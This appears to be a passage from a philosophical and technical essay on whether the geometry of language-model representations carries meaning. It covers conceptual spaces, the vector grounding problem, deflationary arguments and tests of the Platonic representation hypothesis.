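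The geometry is relevant to conceptual roles, but a table of similarities can't contain one. The dot product of "robin" and "bird" is the same in either order, although every robin is a bird and not every bird is a robin. Sakata and colleagues derived maps from the calculation that leads from "Osaka" to "Japan". These maps are better evidence because they have a direction, and adding or subtracting their results changes the model's answers. In Piantadosi and Hill's example, a symbol means "and" if combining it with the symbols for true and false gives the right results. Its position in latent space matters only insofar as it affects those combinations.

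Piantadosi and Hill argue that text contains conceptual roles because human conceptual roles produced it, so a learner can try to work backwards from the text to the roles. They compare this with a 1980 result in which physicists recovered the shape of a system with several dimensions from a single series of measurements. The comparison makes it risky to claim without evidence that a learner can't infer something from text. It doesn't prove that text contains enough information, and Piantadosi and Hill don't claim it does.

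Another objection to the theory, from Coelho Mollo and Millière, is that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally coherent, so something besides coherence has to connect a network to our world rather than an imaginary one. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly argues that even a theory based on inference has to include some interaction with the world, such as pointing and saying "this is a cat". Words like "and" or "therefore" may be an exception, because their logical role could be all the meaning they have.

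### Concepts as regions of a space

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that concepts are themselves geometrical. In his account, qualities such as hue, brightness and pitch are dimensions, and dimensions that belong together form a domain. Hue, saturation and brightness, for example, form the domain of colour. The closer two points in a domain are, the more similar they are. A natural property such as red is a *convex* region, which means that every shade between two red shades is also red. The most typical examples lie near the centre of the region. A concept like "apple" combines regions from several domains, including colour, shape and taste.

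Language models meet some of these conditions. Some subspaces behave like domains, such as the largely separate ones for hierarchies of places and of people. Nearness matches similarity only loosely. Models do worst on the condition about typical examples, since cosines between examples and their category names matched human typicality ratings poorly.

Convex regions at the output are not evidence that a model has learned concepts. Because the unembedding is linear, the region of hidden states where a given token scores highest is always convex, even in a model with random weights. Suppose "fish" scores 3 and "help" scores 2 at one hidden state, and they score 5 and 1 at another. Halfway between the two states, their scores are the averages, 4 and 1.5, so "fish" still scores higher.

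Convexity can fail elsewhere. Steering Llama in a straight line between two means made its predictions far too spread out, so the states for confident predictions don't form a convex region unless "between" is defined along the curve that contains the means. Gärdenfors's theory can accommodate this, since hues lie on a circle. But then we need the right definition of "between" before we can test for convexity. A theory of human concepts can take that definition from people's similarity judgments, but for a model it has to come from experiments on how the model uses the space.

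Even a perfect match would leave out part of Gärdenfors's theory, because his basic dimensions, such as hue and pitch, get much of their content from perception. A direction in a language model that behaves like hue needs some other connection to colours.

### How a vector could refer to something

The name "vector grounding problem" comes from the *symbol grounding problem*, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find that every definition leads to more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that replacing symbols with vectors doesn't by itself solve this problem.

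They distinguish five things that people call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation to |
|---|---|
| Referential | The thing itself |
| Sensorimotor | Representations of perceptions and movements |
| Relational | Other words or concepts |
| Communicative | What the other speaker understands |
| Epistemic | A store of facts |

Only the first connects a representation to the world. The others connect it to further representations, which must themselves be connected to the world. Adding cameras or robot arms to a model doesn't change this. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that learns from recordings of everything millions of people have seen, heard and done. It would associate "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick, but it would still only be predicting recordings. They conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient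 for reference.

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) argues that two conditions are together sufficient for an internal state to be semantic. The state must carry information about a thing in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Smoke meets only the first condition. It carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent fire because it has no such function. Neurons in the first visual area of the brain meet both, since they respond to edges and evolution kept them because they do. If such a neuron fires when there is no edge, it has made an error, because it has failed to do what evolution selected it for.

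Language models plausibly meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can refer to it because they learned the word from others, in a chain that leads back to someone who had contact with it. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes to Mandelkern and Linzen a similar argument that a model may inherit reference from the linguistic community whose text it learns from. A critic can answer that people who learn about uranium from books have at least handled metal and seen rocks, while a model has no direct contact with anything. In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this complete dependence on others is a substantial difference from the biological case.

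The second condition is harder to meet. Predicting the next token is a task within language, and a wrong prediction isn't in itself a false statement. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mostly on a later stage of training, in which people rank a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they would rank highly. Truthfulness is one of the usual criteria, so success depends on how the world is, and a model that produces a false statement fails at what this training selected it for. They add, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in strictly rule-governed domains. For example, a model that predicts legal moves in a board game may track the pieces because this improves its predictions.

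The argument from human rankings has two problems. First, people reward answers they believe, so if the raters share a mistake, training selects for it. One could equally say that the model's function is to produce answers that raters accept. Second, most of the geometry predates this stage. GPT-2 has a circle of weekdays and word2vec has parallelograms, and neither went through such training, so the argument can't show that GPT-2's circle refers to the days of the week. For a modern chatbot, one would have to show that the later training kept or strengthened a structure because it made answers more accurate. Dalla Riva describes how later training could do this by restoring distinctions that next-token prediction supports only weakly, but he demonstrates it in very small models. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but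 argues that the problem is still unsolved.

### The argument for the semantic description

These theories make it possible to state the case for the semantic description as an argument:

1. The geometry mirrors relations among things in the world.
2. It does so because those things shaped the text.
3. The model uses the geometry.
4. Therefore the geometry represents those things.

The evidence for the first premise is good in several domains. Besides months and places, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite an experiment in which GPT-3 was given a few colour names with their RGB codes and then produced good codes for other colour names. Another study found that the arrangement of colour words in language models resembles a standard colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look to people.

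The second premise excludes coincidences. A cloud may be shaped like France, but France didn't cause the shape. The circle of months, by contrast, gets its order from the seasons. In text written only in Australia, "beach" would appear with December and "ski" with July, and the vectors would change accordingly.

The third premise varies most from case to case. Interventions are better evidence for it than the model's written account of its reasoning, which may be a rationalisation. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* cites analyses in which a model sometimes represented the right answer before it had written out the reasoning that supposedly led there. Interventions show that Haiku uses its curve of character counts to break lines, which is probably the most complete case so far. But a character count is a fact about text, so this case shows that a language model can represent something, but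 not that it represents anything outside language.

The hierarchy of places is a better example for that purpose. It mirrors geography, geography influenced the text, and interventions on it often changed Llama's answers. But we have no way to say when the representation is wrong. Among Sakata and colleagues' examples, the representation of Leping, a city in China, matched the direction for India best. The error was apparently in the researchers' estimate of the direction, because they had kept only relations about which the model answered correctly, so Llama had chosen the right country when asked directly. To attribute an error to the model itself, we would need to know what the state is for, which is why Coelho Mollo and Millière add a history of selection. Without that condition, the argument supports functional meaning and a causal connection to the world, but doesn't quite establish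 reference in their sense.

### The deflationary argument

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Training rewards a model only for prediction, under limits on dimensions, precision and data.
2. The statistics of the text and these limits explain the geometry.
3. What we can explain without mentioning meaning is not semantic.

It would follow that the geometry is not semantic.

The first premise is true of the main stage of training, but learning to predict text may not be separate from learning about the world. Dalla Riva's theorem implies that an ideal predictor has to preserve every difference in the world that leads to different text. It can ignore only differences that never affect text. He calls two states of the world *linguistically equivalent* if no context distinguishes them, and notes that an agent with senses might tell such states apart. Training only on prediction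 therefore limits which facts a model can represent, but it doesn't imply that the model represents none.

Kelly also objects that "it predicts the next token" describes the problem a system solves but hardly describes its method. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished these two from each other and from the physical parts that carry out the method. Kelly compares the phrase to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river has the tributaries it has. Two systems with the same objective could use quite different methods, and only one of them might represent the calendar.

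The second premise is partly established. For word embeddings, the mathematics of co-occurrence predicts the shapes in detail. But transformers also separate the two senses of "May" and compare curves of character counts, and no current theory derives either ability from word counts. Someone could extend the explanation to these cases, so it is better to grant the premise and ask whether the conclusion follows.

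The argument fails because its third premise is false. A structure can have meaning even if we can explain it without mentioning meaning. If software draws a map of Paris from satellite images, we can explain the position of every line by optics and the program alone, and the result is still a map of Paris. The same goes for the thermometer. A defender of the premise can reply that these things have meaning only because people read them, and that a model's vectors mean something only to the researchers who plot them.

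The brain is a harder case for that reply. Chemistry, development and natural selection could in principle explain why a neuron in the visual area responds to edges, and the rest of the brain can use that response without anyone reading the neuron. If an explanation without meaning ruled out meaning, human brains wouldn't represent anything either. Someone might accept that conclusion, but it would no longer be a claim about language models in particular. Or they might name a difference between brains and models, such as direct contact with the world. That is reasonable, but it replaces the third premise with a theory of grounding. Kelly reports that Millière and Buckner use the term "deflationary fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a system with a lower-level description has only that description.

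One reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding more causal links changes nothing in principle. The reader is right about understanding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that models' internal states can be about things, not that models understand them. Another reader asks how a language model differs from an industrial controller, whose internal states people also adjust until it works. The controller's state may represent the temperature in a very thin sense. If so, saying that a model's vectors represent something is a weaker claim than it sounds.

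A better version of the third premise would be that a structure isn't about certain things if its explanation doesn't involve them. This rules out some of the geometry. The right angles between "animal" and "mammal" also appeared for nonsense categories and random vectors, so their explanation doesn't involve mammals. Similarly, the meanings of two rare words don't explain why both drifted away from the hidden states. But the order of the months isn't ruled out, because its explanation involves the seasons. The deflationary argument is therefore strong against particular patterns but weak as a general argument.

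### Reading a calendar into random points

The deflationist has a better reply, which is to challenge the first premise of the semantic argument. Philosophers have known since the 1920s that a mapping between two structures is trivial to find if the relations can be chosen freely. For example, we can scatter 12 points at random, label them with the months, and define "follows" as the relation that holds from the January point to the February point, from the February point to the March point, and so on. Under this relation, the points mirror the calendar perfectly. Any 12 distinct vectors would do, so mirroring the world would be trivial.

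This works only because we chose the relation after seeing the points. If we decide in advance that neighbouring months must be neighbours on a circle, the result is no longer trivial. Ignoring rotations and reflections, twelve points can be arranged around a circle in 11!/2 orders, or about 20 million, and only one of these matches the calendar.

The deflationist can still object that nearness may be no more natural to the model than a relation we made up, since the model's outputs don't determine the angles between its vectors. Interventions help answer this objection because they can identify the relation the model computes with. Haiku's attention heads line up two curves in a way that depends on the order of the counts, and an arbitrary relation between the same 150 vectors wouldn't support this. There is no such evidence for the order of the months, since Llama adds months with base-10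 arithmetic.

A second difficulty is that, even with the right relation, a structure's shape can't determine what it represents. A circle of 12 evenly spaced points fits the months, the hours on a clock face and the 12 notes of the chromatic scale equally well. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore hold that resemblance can contribute to reference but needs causal and historical connections as well. The model's inputs provide some of these connections. The word "June" puts the model at one point on the circle, and people write "June" because of a particular part of the year.

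### Whether different models find the same structure

If things in the world shape the geometry, models that learn from different data about the same things should end up with similar geometries. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They argued that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text. In Dalla Riva's summary, the representations converge because models have to solve more general tasks and have greater capacity, and because training favours simple solutions.

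To test it, researchers give matching inputs to both models, such as photographs to one and their captions to the other. One popular measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), subtracts the average vector from each model's representations, computes each model's Gram matrix, and takes the cosine between the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. Another, *mutual k-nearest neighbours*, finds the *k* inputs nearest to each input in each model and computes the fraction that the models share. With *k* = 10, if a photograph of a dog and its caption share 4 neighbours, the score for that pair is 0.4.

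*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that a model's size inflates these scores. Random vectors in a very wide space are nearly perpendicular, so if two unrelated models have many more dimensions than there are test inputs, their Gram matrices are both close to the identity and therefore match. For independent random vectors with *d* dimensions and *n* inputs, the expected CKA is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for 100 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,000. Real representations vary more in some directions than others, which reduces the effect. The expected neighbour score for unrelated models doesn't depend on width. With *k* neighbours it is *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs.

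Depth adds a second bias, because researchers usually compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the inputs, so that the photograph of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and recomputing the highest score many times. They use these shuffled scores to set a threshold and count only the part of the real score above it. If the real score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. After this correction, the convergence that CKA and similar global measures had suggested largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances to those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call the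 narrower claim that models converge on which things are near which the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network. These are the links at which separate pieces merge in persistent homology. The score is the share of links that two models have in common. It remained well above chance after the correction and generally rose with model size, as the neighbour score did. So models seem to agree on how things are related both locally and globally.

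They then required the models to agree on the length of each shared link as well, and the agreement weakened as the requirement became stricter. A link counts by the factor

exp(−|log(length in model X / length in model Y)| / τ),

after both models' distances have been put on a common scale. With τ = 1, a link twice as long in one model counts half. With τ = 0.01, a mismatch of 1% already reduces it to 0.37, and the strictest setting, 0.0001, does the same for a mismatch of 0.01%. Two models that agreed on every distance to within 5% would score almost zero at either of these settings. The strict results show that the distances aren't identical, which few people would have expected of separately trained networks, and they leave room for a good deal of approximate agreement.

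Global convergence of distances may also be possible. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this convergence can disappear from CKA scores because of how the correction handles the highest score across layers. They also point out that the original hypothesis claims far more than its main evidence, overlap between neighbours, supports.

The overlap in neighbours between models is a serious problem for the strong resource description. If models only had to keep inputs apart, an image model and a text model would share neighbours only by chance. A shortage of room also does not easily explain why the overlap increases with model size. In the autoencoder that rebuilt lists of words, related words stopped being especially close as the model grew, whereas here larger models share more neighbours.

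It is less clear that image and language models converge on reality. People choose what to photograph and write the captions, so both kinds of model could be learning how humans divide up the world, and the agreement would look the same. A better test would use an image model trained on footage from cameras nobody had aimed at anything in particular. Convergence also doesn't show that either model uses the shared structure.

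Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that models have "alien" contents, which follow whatever distinctions were useful in training instead of human concepts. Agreement between models can't rule this out, because two models could share the same alien contents. Comparisons with people are more informative. The match between angles in Llama and human ratings of words suggests that at least some of Llama's contents correspond to human concepts. But the ratings covered only scales that people use, so the comparison could not have detected a concept that no human has.
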